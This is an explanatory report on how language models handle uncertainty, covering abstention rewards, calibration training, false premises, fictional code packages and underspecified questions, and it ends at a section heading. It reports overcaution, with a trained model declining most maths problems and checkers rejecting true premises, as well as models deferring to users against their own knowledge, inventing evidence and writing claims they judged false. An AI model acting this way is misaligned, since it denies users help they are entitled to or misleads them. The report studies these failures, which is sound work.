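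The right-or-wrong reward increased both right and wrong answers, because the model no longer declined any questions. Compared with that model, the one trained with the three-valued reward gave about 6 percentage points fewer right answers and 43 points fewer wrong ones. Training with the three-valued reward cut Qwen's wrong answers from 61.4% to 12.9%, but also reduced its right answers from 22.7% to 18.6%. When Llama had retrieved documents to work from, the three-valued reward raised its right answers from 37.7% to 44.4% and cut its wrong ones from 54.1% to 18.8%.

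Llama trained on the three-value reward declined 84.5% of the CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, and got the other 15.5% wrong. The version trained on the right-or-wrong reward got nearly all of these questions wrong.

The researchers' main score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. The three-valued reward trains the model to raise this same score, so the method unsurprisingly does best on it. The separate shares of right, wrong and declined answers are better evidence.

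### When a model declines too often

An older method, R-Tuning, uses examples to teach a model to decline to answer. In the version that Wei and colleagues tested, they sampled 256 answers to each training question. If none was right, they trained the model to reply "I don't know" to that question.

A model trained this way on CRAG declined 91.3% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, and solved 2.4%, down from 83% before the training. It had apparently learned to reply "I don't know" often without learning when that reply is appropriate. The model trained with the three-valued reward declined 2.7% of the same problems and solved 84.6%.

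Reinforcement learning can also make a model too cautious if the reward for declining to answer is too high. Wei and colleagues trained Llama with three different rewards for "I don't know" and tested it on CRAG with retrieved documents. The second column follows from the rewards, and the share of right answers is 100% minus the shares of wrong and declined answers.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Answering pays if the chance of being right exceeds | Right | Wrong | Declined |
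|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 7.5 points and right answers by only about one point. Raising it again to +0.5 reduced right answers more than wrong ones, by 6.1 points compared with 3.6.

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 is best, which is true if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. If the harm is three times the good, the most cautious version scores higher, at 3.1 against −1.6.

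### Scoring a stated confidence

Instead of fixing one threshold in training, developers can have the model state how sure it is and let the user decide what to trust. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced a method called RLCR, in which the model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. Its reward is

$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

where $a$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model earns a point for a right answer and loses the squared gap between its confidence and the result.

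| Answer | Stated confidence $q$ | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | 1 − 0.1² | 0.99 |
| Right | 0.2 | 1 − 0.8² | 0.36 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | 0 − 0.2² | −0.04 |
| Wrong | 0.9 | 0 − 0.9² | −0.81 |

The penalty for a wrong answer is about twenty times as large at a confidence of 0.9 as at 0.2. A model still can't do well by always stating a low confidence, because it would lose most of the reward for its right answers.

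If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states a confidence of $q$, the expected reward is $2pq - q^2$. This is highest when $q = p$, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 30%, the expected reward is 0.09 when the model states 0.3, but −0.27 when it states 0.9. When the stated confidence is accurate, the expected reward is $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

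Other ways of scoring confidence can break this second property. A logarithmic score is common in forecasting, but its penalty has no upper limit. If RLCR used it in place of the squared gap, a model with a 50% chance of being right would earn an average reward of at most about −0.19, but it could get 0 by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* leaves open how to turn a stated confidence into a decision to answer or decline. One option is a program that shows an answer only if the confidence reaches a threshold $t$. The program scores $a - t$ for showing an answer, where $a$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and 0 for declining. This is the penalty scoring of Kalai and colleagues on a different scale. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proves that the RLCR reward is exactly twice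 this score averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, so training with RLCR prepares a model for use at any threshold.

### How well stated confidence works

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. For comparison, they trained a second copy only to answer correctly and asked for its confidence only at test time.

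The two models were about equally accurate, at 62.1% for RLCR and 63.0% for ordinary training. To measure calibration, the researchers grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between that confidence and the share of answers that were right. This calibration error was 0.37 with ordinary training and 0.03 with RLCR. On six other question sets, the original model's error was 0.40. Ordinary training raised it to 0.46 and RLCR lowered it to 0.21, but an average gap of 21 percentage points is still large.

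This comparison favors RLCR because the ordinary model was not trained to state its confidence. A fairer comparison is with a separate model that the researchers trained to predict whether the ordinary model's answers were right. That separate model's calibration error was close to RLCR's, at 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other sets, but RLCR has the practical advantage of needing only one model.

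Good calibration is also not enough to decide which answers to withhold. A model that is right 62% of the time and attaches "62%" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. AUROC measures how well confidence separates them. RLCR scored 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on the other sets, while the separate model scored 0.66 and 0.58. With an AUROC of 0.69, a wrong answer gets higher confidence than a right one almost a third of the time. A threshold strict enough to block most wrong answers would also block many right ones.

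Later methods build on this reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses while still reasoning. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds rewards for coverage, the share of questions a model can answer while keeping its error rate within a chosen limit. Coverage depends on giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, and RLCR is weak at this. The researchers kept the squared-gap term partly because coverage rewards can be noisy early in training, but found that removing it made little difference or even helped.

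### Questions that nobody should answer directly

A better-informed model could answer most of the questions in these experiments. Other questions have no good direct answer, at least as the user has asked them. *AbstentionBench* (2025), by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, collects more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets and sorts them into six kinds. Of the examples below, only the question about the dog is theirs.

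| Kind | Problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown answer | Nobody knows. | Is there life elsewhere in our galaxy? |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue. | When did Australia move its capital to Sydney? |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since the model's training. | Who won last night's election? |
| Subjective | The answer depends on a person's views. | Is it wrong to eat meat? |
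| Underspecified context | The question lacks a necessary fact. | How much prednisone should my dog get at 5 mg per kilo? |
| Underspecified intent | The user's meaning is unclear. | How far is it to Springfield? |

To make some of the questions, the researchers took maths and science problems and deleted everything except the final question.

The researchers counted a reply as an abstention if it said "I don't know", added a caveat, gave a partial answer, or pointed out what was missing. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each reply abstained, and agreed with human labels 88% of the time on a sample. The main score is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Because a model could get a perfect score by never answering, the researchers also included answerable questions, and found that when models abstained, they were generally right to do so.

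The 20 models tested date from 2024 and early 2025. Scores ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Larger versions of Llama did hardly any better than smaller ones.

Training for reasoning made abstention worse. The researchers compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen2.5 32B. Abstention fell by an average of 24%, and it fell even on maths and science, the focus of reasoning training. When a maths problem lacked a necessary fact, s1.1 sometimes made one up and used it to solve the problem.

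Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed level or fell. Its reasoning often included doubts that were missing from the final answer, so a reader who sees only the answer misses the warning.

The researchers also tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Training on demonstrations and on human preferences mostly improved abstention, although training on demonstrations sharply reduced it on questions with missing context. The last stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, reduced abstention. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* found the same effect on unanswerable maths problems.

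Kirichenko and colleagues found that both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often when the prompt described the situations in which they should not answer, without many more unnecessary abstentions. The researchers doubt that a prompt can make up for poor reasoning about uncertainty, but the result shows that the models could recognise more unanswerable questions than they normally declined to answer.

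Reasoning training that rewards only right answers can make models less likely to say that they do not know. The evidence for this comes from only a few open models, all now old, so it is a poor guide to how often today's models abstain.

### Released models in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, covers two versions of the same model. Mythos has the looser safeguards. The card includes Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.1 on the public questions of AA-Omniscience, without web search.

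Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score of 0.57 was slightly lower than that of Mythos 5, though within the margin of error, and higher than that of every other Claude model. Since the net score barely changed, the model gained about as many wrong answers as right ones. This roughly breaks even if each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, but it is a loss wherever a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

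The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* that Fable 5.1 declined only 2% of the questions, and blames overconfidence. Given the net score, it would then have answered nearly four fifths of the questions correctly and about a fifth wrongly. Artificial Analysis measured only 67% accuracy for the model on its original questions, so the two tests must have differed in their settings, questions or grading. The 2% is therefore a poor guide to how the model would do in Artificial Analysis' own tests.

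Claude Fable 5 showed the same pattern before version 5.1. It ranked first on AA-Omniscience for accuracy but 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it didn't know the right one, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Version 5.2, released in November, declined or only partly answered about 9% of the revised questions. Because the questions changed, this figure doesn't show whether Anthropic has made the model more cautious.

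Gemini 4 Argon's low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience shows that a leading model doesn't have to guess so often, but the rate alone doesn't show how many questions the model declined that it could have answered correctly.

A model can also state a falsehood without being uncertain. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 would contradict its stated beliefs under pressure from a user or from the developer's instructions. Mowshowitz reports that it kept to those beliefs 85% of the time, down from 91% for Mythos 5. In some cases the instructions called for a conspiracy theory, such as that the moon landing was faked, and the model wrote it after identifying the claim in its reasoning as false and harmless. Rewarding models for admitting ignorance would do little to prevent this, because the model had already recognized that the claim was false.

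Calibration is even harder to train where no answer key exists. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 to plan scientific work. Anthropic found the model "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty", as it overestimated the originality of small variations on existing work. A reward like RLCR's depends on whether each answer was right, and experts can disagree about whether an idea is new.

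### What developers ask for

Developers' written rules already favour admitting uncertainty. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

The RLCR reward produces the same order. If the model states a confidence of 0.9 when it is sure and 0.2 when it is unsure, a sure correct answer scores 0.99, an unsure correct answer 0.36, an unsure wrong answer −0.04 and a sure wrong answer −0.81. Declining to answer would score zero, between the two unsure answers. Most benchmarks instead treat declining to answer and both kinds of wrong answer as equally bad.

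Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the values the company wants Claude to have, states that Claude should be calibrated, acknowledging what it doesn't know and expressing neither more nor less confidence than it has. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, lists calibration among the properties the company assesses and describes it as including "not guessing when confidence is low".

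These rules don't settle the hardest question, which is how sure a model should be before it answers. That depends on how much better it is to give no answer than a wrong one, and OpenAI ranks the first above the second without specifying the difference. A model that is 40% sure could meet Anthropic's standard by declining or by giving its best guess with a clear warning. The guess might help someone trying to remember the name of a film, but someone about to give prednisone to a dog would be better off without it.

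## Why do chatbots accept false premises in a question?

In September 2025 the British consumer organisation Which? asked six AI tools, "How should I invest my £25k annual Isa allowance?" Which? had deliberately overstated the allowance for Isas, which are tax-free savings or investment accounts. The most anyone could pay in that year was £20,000. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* reports that ChatGPT and Copilot missed the mistake and gave advice on investing the full £25,000, which could have led a saver to break the tax rules. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected the figure, and Meta AI and Perplexity also suggested what to do with the other £5,000.

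The test had 40 questions on money, law, health and diet, and consumer rights and travel, with one deliberately faulty or garbled question in each of the four areas. Experts, some from Which?'s own money and legal helplines, marked 228 answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility. The overall scores, in Which?'s *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice*, were 71% for Perplexity, 70% for the AI Overviews in Google search, 69% for Gemini, 68% for Copilot, 64% for ChatGPT and 55% for Meta AI. Meta AI came last and still caught the Isa mistake, so a good overall score is no guarantee that a chatbot will notice a false premise. (With one answer per tool, the Isa question can't rank them either.)

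ChatGPT may not have known the limit, may have known it without comparing it with the question, or may have gone along with the user anyway. Experiments that separate these causes show that ignorance is only part of the problem, because models often accept premises they reject when asked about them directly. Developers can make a model check every premise, but the checkers tested so far also reject many true ones.

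### What a question takes for granted

The user in the Isa test assumed a £25,000 allowance without asserting it, by writing "my £25k annual Isa allowance". Linguists call such a background assumption a *presupposition*. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025) gives the example of Peter, who believes that France has a king and asks Mary how old the king is. If she answers "65", Peter will think that she also believes France has a king. To correct him, she has to object to the question instead of answering it.

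Some words carry presuppositions, including "the" and verbs such as "know", "discover" and "resent". For example, "Did voters discover that the party wants to abandon the euro?" presupposes that the party wants to abandon it. Answering either "yes" or "no" leaves that assumption unchallenged.

Listeners normally accept what a speaker takes for granted, even if it is news to them. This is called *accommodation*. For example, a colleague can say "I have to collect my sister from the station" without first establishing that they have a sister. Conversation would be tedious if listeners questioned every assumption, and speakers are usually right about such things. Listeners also hesitate to contradict someone because doing so can embarrass the speaker, which politeness researchers call a threat to the speaker's "face".

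Accommodating a question's premises is riskier for a chatbot, because people ask it about things they don't know well. The resident of Larkmoor can be relied on to know which car they drive, but not whether the council allows a one-month grace period.

### Does the model know better?

Each possible cause calls for a different experiment:

| Possible cause | What would have happened with the Isa | How to test for it |
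|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't know that the premise is false. | It had no correct figure for the allowance. | Ask about the premise directly. |
| The model knows, but nothing prompts it to check. | It had the figure but went straight to investments. | Tell it to look for false premises, or reword the request. |
| The model knows, but defers to the user. | It went along with £25,000 because the user seemed sure. | Keep the false claim the same and change how sure the speaker sounds, or who is speaking. |

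Lachenmaier and colleagues compared direct questions with loaded ones about the positions of four German parties on 38 issues in the 2024 European election. For each position, they asked two direct questions three times each, one whose correct answer was "yes" and one whose correct answer was "no". They also asked loaded questions that presupposed the opposite of the party's real position, and people classified the replies.

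| Model | Direct questions answered correctly | False premise accepted | Unclear reply | False premise rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.5% | 41.4% | 20.5% | 38.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.4% | 31.3% | 48.1% | 20.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 61.6% | 64.1% | 25.5% | 10.4% |

Llama did little better than chance on the direct questions, so a lack of knowledge may explain much of its failure. GPT-4o's results also depended on what information it had. When it had answered at most one of the six direct questions correctly, it accepted the false premise in all three attempts for 85% of the loaded questions. When it had answered all six correctly, it rejected the premise in all three attempts for only 53%. In the other 47%, it failed at least once to correct the user even though it evidently had the right information about the party's position.

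Lachenmaier and colleagues suspect that chatbots accept false premises because of something like human face-saving. GPT-4o answered direct questions correctly 89.5% of the time when the correct answer was "yes", but only 63.6% of the time when it was "no". This gap is consistent with deference to the user but doesn't prove it, because a general habit of saying yes would produce the same gap.

All three models are old, but Anthropic ran a similar test on newer ones for its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The questions referred to made-up concepts, fictional theories and non-existent research. Each came in a direct form ("Does X exist?") and in a form that assumed X was real ("How is X typically applied?"). Anthropic counted a model as dishonest if it rejected X when asked directly but treated X as real when answering the other question. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports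 scores of 80.0% for Mythos Preview, 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The chart's caption calls these dishonesty rates, but the card describes Mythos Preview as the most consistent model, so a higher score must be better. A later model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 77.2%.

Ignorance can't explain the failures that fit this definition, because the model has just answered the direct question correctly. The definition excludes a model that treats the invented theory as real both times, since its answers are wrong but consistent. The scores may therefore differ from the share of false premises that each model would correct.

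The honesty section of Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists no separate test of false premises. The card does report that Mythos 5.1 accepts users' unverifiable claims to be authorised somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does, which is a related weakness.

### Reasoning helps a little

A model that reasons before it answers has a chance to detect a false premise. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested whether such models do, using about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge. They asked about each claim in five ways, which differed in how strongly the question assumed the claim was true.

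| Strength | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Asks neutrally | Do carrots cure short sight? |
| 1 | Hints at a belief | I think carrots might cure short sight. Do they? |
| 2 | Treats the claim as settled | Which studies showed that carrots cure short sight? |
| 3 | Requests a text that supports it | Write an article on how carrots cure short sight. |
| 4 | Demands a text with evidence | Write a report proving that carrots cure short sight, with citations. |

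A language model classified each reply as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing with it or staying neutral, and its labels closely matched those of human annotators on a sample. The next table shows the share of false claims that each model contradicted in December 2025, averaged over the five strengths.

| Model | Little or no reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 45% | 58% |
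| Qwen 3 8B | 55% | 67% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 60% | 66% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 63% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 74% |

Reasoning raised accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points on true, false and mixed claims together. The reasoning models still left 26% to 42% of the false claims unchallenged.

The models did worse as the user stated the false claim more strongly, and at the strongest wording they failed to challenge 37% to 70% of the claims. The claims were the same at every strength, so missing knowledge can't explain the decline. Part of it may come from following instructions. A user who demands a report proving a claim has given an instruction as well as a false premise, and a model might follow it much as it would write one side of a debate. The results for milder wordings are a better guide to what happens when a user is simply mistaken.

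Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 replies in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model expressed uncertainty in its reasoning, then usually made small errors while gathering evidence and built a confident case on them. In 43% of the replies, the model selected or misrepresented facts to suit the claim, and in about 12% it invented evidence, almost always when the user had asked for an article or report. The researchers think models treat agreement as what the user wants. They add that a wrong step in mathematics often becomes apparent later, whereas nothing forces a model to revisit a wrong step in a non-mathematical argument, such as one about carrots.

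These figures cover claims of all kinds, many of them obscure. Current chatbots do far better on well-known political falsehoods. In the 2026 election study, they rarely endorsed the false claim in a leading question asked in English.

### Deferring to a user and deferring to a source

Researchers can isolate deference by starting with questions that a model answers correctly, then having someone endorse a wrong answer. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) did this with trivia questions and eight models. In one version, a user claimed to be a domain expert who was "pretty sure" of the wrong answer. In another, a note attributed the same answer to "the verified source".

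The note made seven of the eight models abandon 45% to 88% of their correct answers, and in most of them it did more damage than the self-declared expert did. Neither increased wrong answers in the eighth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

For some open models, Kumar and Chopra also found the pattern of internal activity that went with each kind of endorsement, and removed it while the model was running. In Qwen3.5 this changed agreement with the wrong answer as follows:

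| Pattern removed | Agreement with a wrong source | Agreement with a wrong user |
|---|---|---|
| Source endorsement | −70 points | −17 points |
| User endorsement | −11 points | −42 points |

Two other models showed the same difference. Training a model to disagree with users may therefore leave it just as likely to accept a bad search result, so developers have to test for each problem separately.

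This is the most direct evidence that deference can override knowledge, and it is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that models accepted more false premises when the researchers amplified the "hallucination neurons". But the users here stated the wrong answer openly. A presupposition is harder to notice, and a model may accept it without any pressure.

### Packages that nobody published

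Programmers often build on packages, which are ready-made pieces of code downloaded from public registries. Because a registry lists everything available, a researcher can be certain that a package doesn't exist. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 requests that were impossible to fulfil as worded. Many named a fictional package or feature, and others asked for something that logic or mathematics rules out. The researchers also wrote 91 similar requests that could be fulfilled, and gave both sets to 17 models that anyone can download.

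The models wrote baseless code for 54% of the impossible requests and refused 31%. For the remaining 15%, they found a valid workaround, such as correcting a misspelled name. They wrongly refused in only one of 1,547 replies to the solvable requests.

One request was for help with "dotenv-vault-lite", a package that does not exist on npm, the JavaScript registry. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, gave an installation command, a set of options and a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models treated the package as real. This mistake can be dangerous because an attacker can publish malicious code under a name that models tend to accept, then wait for programmers to install it.

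Larger models were much better at recognising things that were impossible than things that did not exist. The table shows how often models wrote baseless code, by number of parameters.

| Type of request | Up to 7 billion | 14 to 32 billion | 80 billion or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruled out by logic or mathematics | 84% | 49% | 32% |
| Plausible but non-existent package or feature | 88% | 71% | 61% |
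| JavaScript and Rust packages only | 100% | 90% | 85% |

A likely reason is that textbooks explain why some problems have no solution, but web pages don't normally state that a package such as dotenv-vault-lite was never published. A model has to infer that from not having seen the name, and this name contains that of a real package, dotenv. Models caught the error more often when something looked odd. They accepted the false premise in 14% of requests with a misspelled package name, compared with 94% of those with a correctly spelled but fictional npm package.

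The wording of the request also mattered. Models wrote baseless code for 64% of requests presented as examples for internal documentation, 44% of those that began "Quick question" and 43% of those from someone learning the language. Requests that mentioned a deadline or a boss fell in between. The pattern fits better with models not checking what looks like settled, routine work than with deference as the main cause, since deference should have led to the most baseless code when a deadline or a boss was mentioned. This evidence is only suggestive because each request appeared in a single wording, although the order stayed the same after Dasu and colleagues allowed for the type of request.

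Of the baseless answers, 19% included a warning that the package might not exist or the task might be impossible, but still provided the code. The share was 29% among the three models with the lowest error rates and 4% among the two oldest. These shares are rough, because a human and the automated grader agreed on such labels only 67% of the time. Still, the model detected a possible problem in these answers, so a tool that withheld the code whenever an answer included such a warning could prevent some of the harm.

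### The price of checking

The obvious remedy is to have a model list a question's premises and check each one before answering. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, compared several methods of this kind, along with simpler prompts and some changes to the models. They scored replies from 1 to 5. They gave a 5 if the model clearly corrected a false premise or, when the premises were true, didn't try to correct anything.

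In almost every setting, the methods that did better on questions with false premises did worse on questions with true ones. Simply asking the question caught the fewest false premises and harmed answers to ordinary questions the least.

Models were weak at checking premises, even when Wang and colleagues gave them the premises already written out and asked only whether each was true. On a set of questions built from a public database, Gemini 3 Flash with web search recognised 94% of the false premises as false but only 76% of the true ones as true. On questions about cancer the figures were 96% and 31%, and letting the model reason first lowered the 31% to 21%. Smaller models often did worse. Llama 3 8B, without any documents, caught 96% of the false premises in the database questions but accepted only 23% of the true ones. Its high score on false premises is little evidence of checking,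 since a program that rejected everything would catch 100%.

How much this matters depends on how common false premises are. Wang and colleagues read 100 questions that people had put to chatbots and found a false premise in about 13. Suppose 1,000 users each ask a question with one premise, and Gemini checks them all at the rates above:

| Type of question | False premises caught, out of 130 | True premises rejected, out of 870 |
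|---|---|---|
| Built from a database | 122 | 206 |
| About cancer | 125 | 600 |

In both cases the chatbot would wrongly contradict more users than it rightly corrected. Wang and colleagues combine the two scores in the same proportions. If $F$ is the average score on questions with a false premise and $T$ the average on the others, the overall score is

$$0.13\,F + 0.87\,T$$

A check improves this only if the increase in $F$ is more than 6.7 times the decrease in $T$. None of the checks met this threshold, and asking the question directly gave the best result.

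That result depends on two debatable choices. The sample of 100 is so small that the true share of false premises could easily be 8% or 20%, and the researchers acknowledge that it is probably higher among people asking about medicine or law. The formula also gives a needless correction the same weight as a missed one. A needless correction usually wastes a minute, but a missed one could lead a saver to break a tax rule by paying £25,000 into an Isa. If a missed false premise did seven times as much harm as a needless correction, a check would be worth having once it raised $F$ by about as much as it lowered $T$.

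Reasoning can have a similar drawback. In tests by Sathyanathan and colleagues, it made Qwen 3 8B better at rejecting false claims but lowered its accuracy on true ones from 77% to 70%. MiniMax-M3, the model that was hardest to fool in the code study, reached its output limit while still reasoning on 28 of 361 requests and gave no answer, although eight of those requests had a valid solution.

A better verifier makes the trade-off much less severe. A registry can settle whether a package exists more conclusively than a web search can settle a claim about cancer, so Dasu and colleagues recommend checking names against registries before a programmer sees the code. The check will still pass if an attacker has published a package under the invented name, or if the name belongs to an unrelated package. For example, one model recommended a package called pywfm for reading oscilloscope files, but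 the real pywfm has nothing to do with oscilloscopes.

Users can avoid the problem by asking about the premise separately and neutrally ("What is the Isa allowance this year?"), but only if they suspect they might be wrong. Otherwise, they depend on the chatbot to address the premise. It can correct a false premise and still help, as Perplexity and Meta AI did when they corrected the Isa figure and went on to give useful advice. When a chatbot can't tell whether a premise is true, it can say what it is assuming and then answer. This gives users a chance to notice a mistake, and takes only a few seconds of their time if they were right.

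## Why do chatbots assume things the user never said?

The saver with the £25,000 Isa allowance told the chatbots something false, but a user can also leave out a fact that the answer depends on. A chatbot that answers anyway has to assume that fact, and it tends to assume whatever is most common in its training data. Models can often detect that something is missing when researchers prompt them to check, but in ordinary answers they rarely ask the user about it. Researchers have trained small models to ask more useful questions. The usual explanation for why large commercial models ask so few is that human raters prefer a complete answer, but this is mostly untested.

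### Several meanings or a missing fact

An ambiguous question has more than one meaning. "Who played Annie?" could refer to the 1982, 1999 or 2014 version of the musical. An underspecified question has one clear meaning but lacks a fact needed to answer it. Nobody can answer "How long will it take Jay to make enough snowballs?" without knowing how many Jay needs and how fast he makes them.

The difference affects what a good reply looks like. A chatbot can name all three Annies in a sentence, but it can't list an answer for every possible number of snowballs. Researchers often group the two kinds of question together. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) counts "Who was the president?" as ambiguous, although it lacks a year.

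Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, distinguish between them and define underspecification exactly. A question is underspecified if its answer, $Y$, is not the same in every situation that fits the known facts and rules. Its degree, $k$, is the smallest number of unknown facts that, once known, would settle $Y$ whatever their values. If some of Jay's snowballs melt while he works, his question has a $k$ of 3, because answering it takes three unknown facts: the number he needs, the number he makes per hour and the number that melt.

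### The most common case

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, split the production of a reply into two parts:

$$P(R \mid C) = \sum_{I} P(R \mid I)\; P(I \mid C)$$

$C$ is the conversation so far, $I$ is something the user might want, and $R$ is the reply. The first factor is how well the model handles a request it has understood, and the second is its guess at what the request is. If the conversation lacks the fact that would settle what the user wants, the model can only go by what people who write such messages usually want, so it answers for an "average user".

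In Larkmoor, that user owns their car. Some chatbots in Full Fact's test gave one UK nation's rule as if it applied everywhere, and they may have made a similar guess.

Such guesses are often right, which makes the habit hard to notice. In a medical test called MediQ, Huang and colleagues found that a model with 30 billion weights got roughly 60% to 70% of cases right from the incomplete first description alone. A test that counts only right answers would give the model credit for these cases even though it never asked for the missing information.

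### Well-cited answers to a different question

Deep research agents are programs that run many searches and write a long report with citations, so a wrong guess at the start can waste the whole job. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (October 2026), Wen, Dong and colleagues studied what happens when users leave things out. They began with three junior researchers who used such an agent for two weeks, and compared 176 of the researchers' first questions with the final versions. The first versions lacked a limit such as a place, period or population in 45% of cases, a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%.

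The team then removed these kinds of details from questions in three existing test sets and gave both versions to three agents. A language model classified the agents' responses, and its labels closely matched human labels on a sample. The table shows the results for ResearchQA, the largest set, with all such details removed. The scores measure how well each answer met the needs expressed in the full question.

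| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness | Score, full question | Score, details removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% | 79% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% | 61% | 22% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% | 84% | 33% |

On the other two sets, the agents showed no awareness in 48% to 86% of responses, and scores fell by 26% to 53%. Some of this drop was unavoidable because the graders expected details that the agents had never seen, and a person who didn't ask for them would have lost marks too.

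After details were removed from the questions, the citations still supported the claims about as well, so a reader who checked them would have found little wrong. When a question about an inhaled drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy no longer mentioned tonsils, DR Tulu wrote largely about patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. But removing "moderate-to-severe" from a question about eczema treatment did no harm, because the agent discussed such cases anyway.

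The agents' searches give more direct evidence of gap-filling. When details were missing, a smaller share of the search terms came from the user's question, and a larger share came from neither the question nor anything the agent had read, so presumably from what the model had learned in training.

In three of the four conditions, responses that stated an assumption lost more quality than those that showed no awareness that information was missing. Stating the assumption didn't necessarily cause the loss. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents noticed missing information mainly in harder cases, where any guess was likely to be wrong. The scores also measured only how well the answer met the original need, so they left out the main benefit of a warning, which is that it lets the reader see that the answer doesn't fit.

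### An early guess that sticks

The user can supply the missing fact later in the conversation, but the model may not recover. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) cut complete instructions into pieces and had a language model, playing the user, reveal at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, such as writing code and solving maths problems, scores fell by an average of 39%. When the models got the same pieces as a list in a single message, they kept 95% of their original score.

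In this test's snowball problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and needs 60, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model given only the first two facts might answer "three hours", which assumes that nothing melts. Jay loses 8 snowballs an hour to melting, so he gains only 12 and needs five hours. To reach the right answer, the model has to discard its first one instead of adjusting it. Laban and Hayashi found that models offered full solutions too early, filled them with assumptions and then relied on them too heavily. Long replies made this worse, because they contained more assumptions that the model could later confuse with the user's requirements.

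All 15 models are old, but Liu and colleagues repeated four of the tasks with newer models and revealed the pieces in a more logical order. GPT-5.2 fell from over 90% to 48.5%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning fell from 94.7% to 60.8%, though both models have since been replaced.

Liu and colleagues conclude that larger models and better training can't solve the problem, because the conversation lacks the necessary information. This explains the first turn well but the last turn poorly, since the user has said everything by then. Their conclusion also conflicts with *Found in Conversation* (2026), which largely closed the gap by training five small open models to hold back in the early turns and then answer as they would have answered a complete request.

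Repeating the facts helps too, but less than giving them all at the start. When the simulated user restated everything at the end, GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks rose from 59% to 77%, compared with 93% for a complete first message. A user whose chat has gone wrong may therefore do better to start a new one with all the facts in a single message. (The simulated users never objected to a wrong assumption, as a real person might.)

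### Noticing a gap without asking about it

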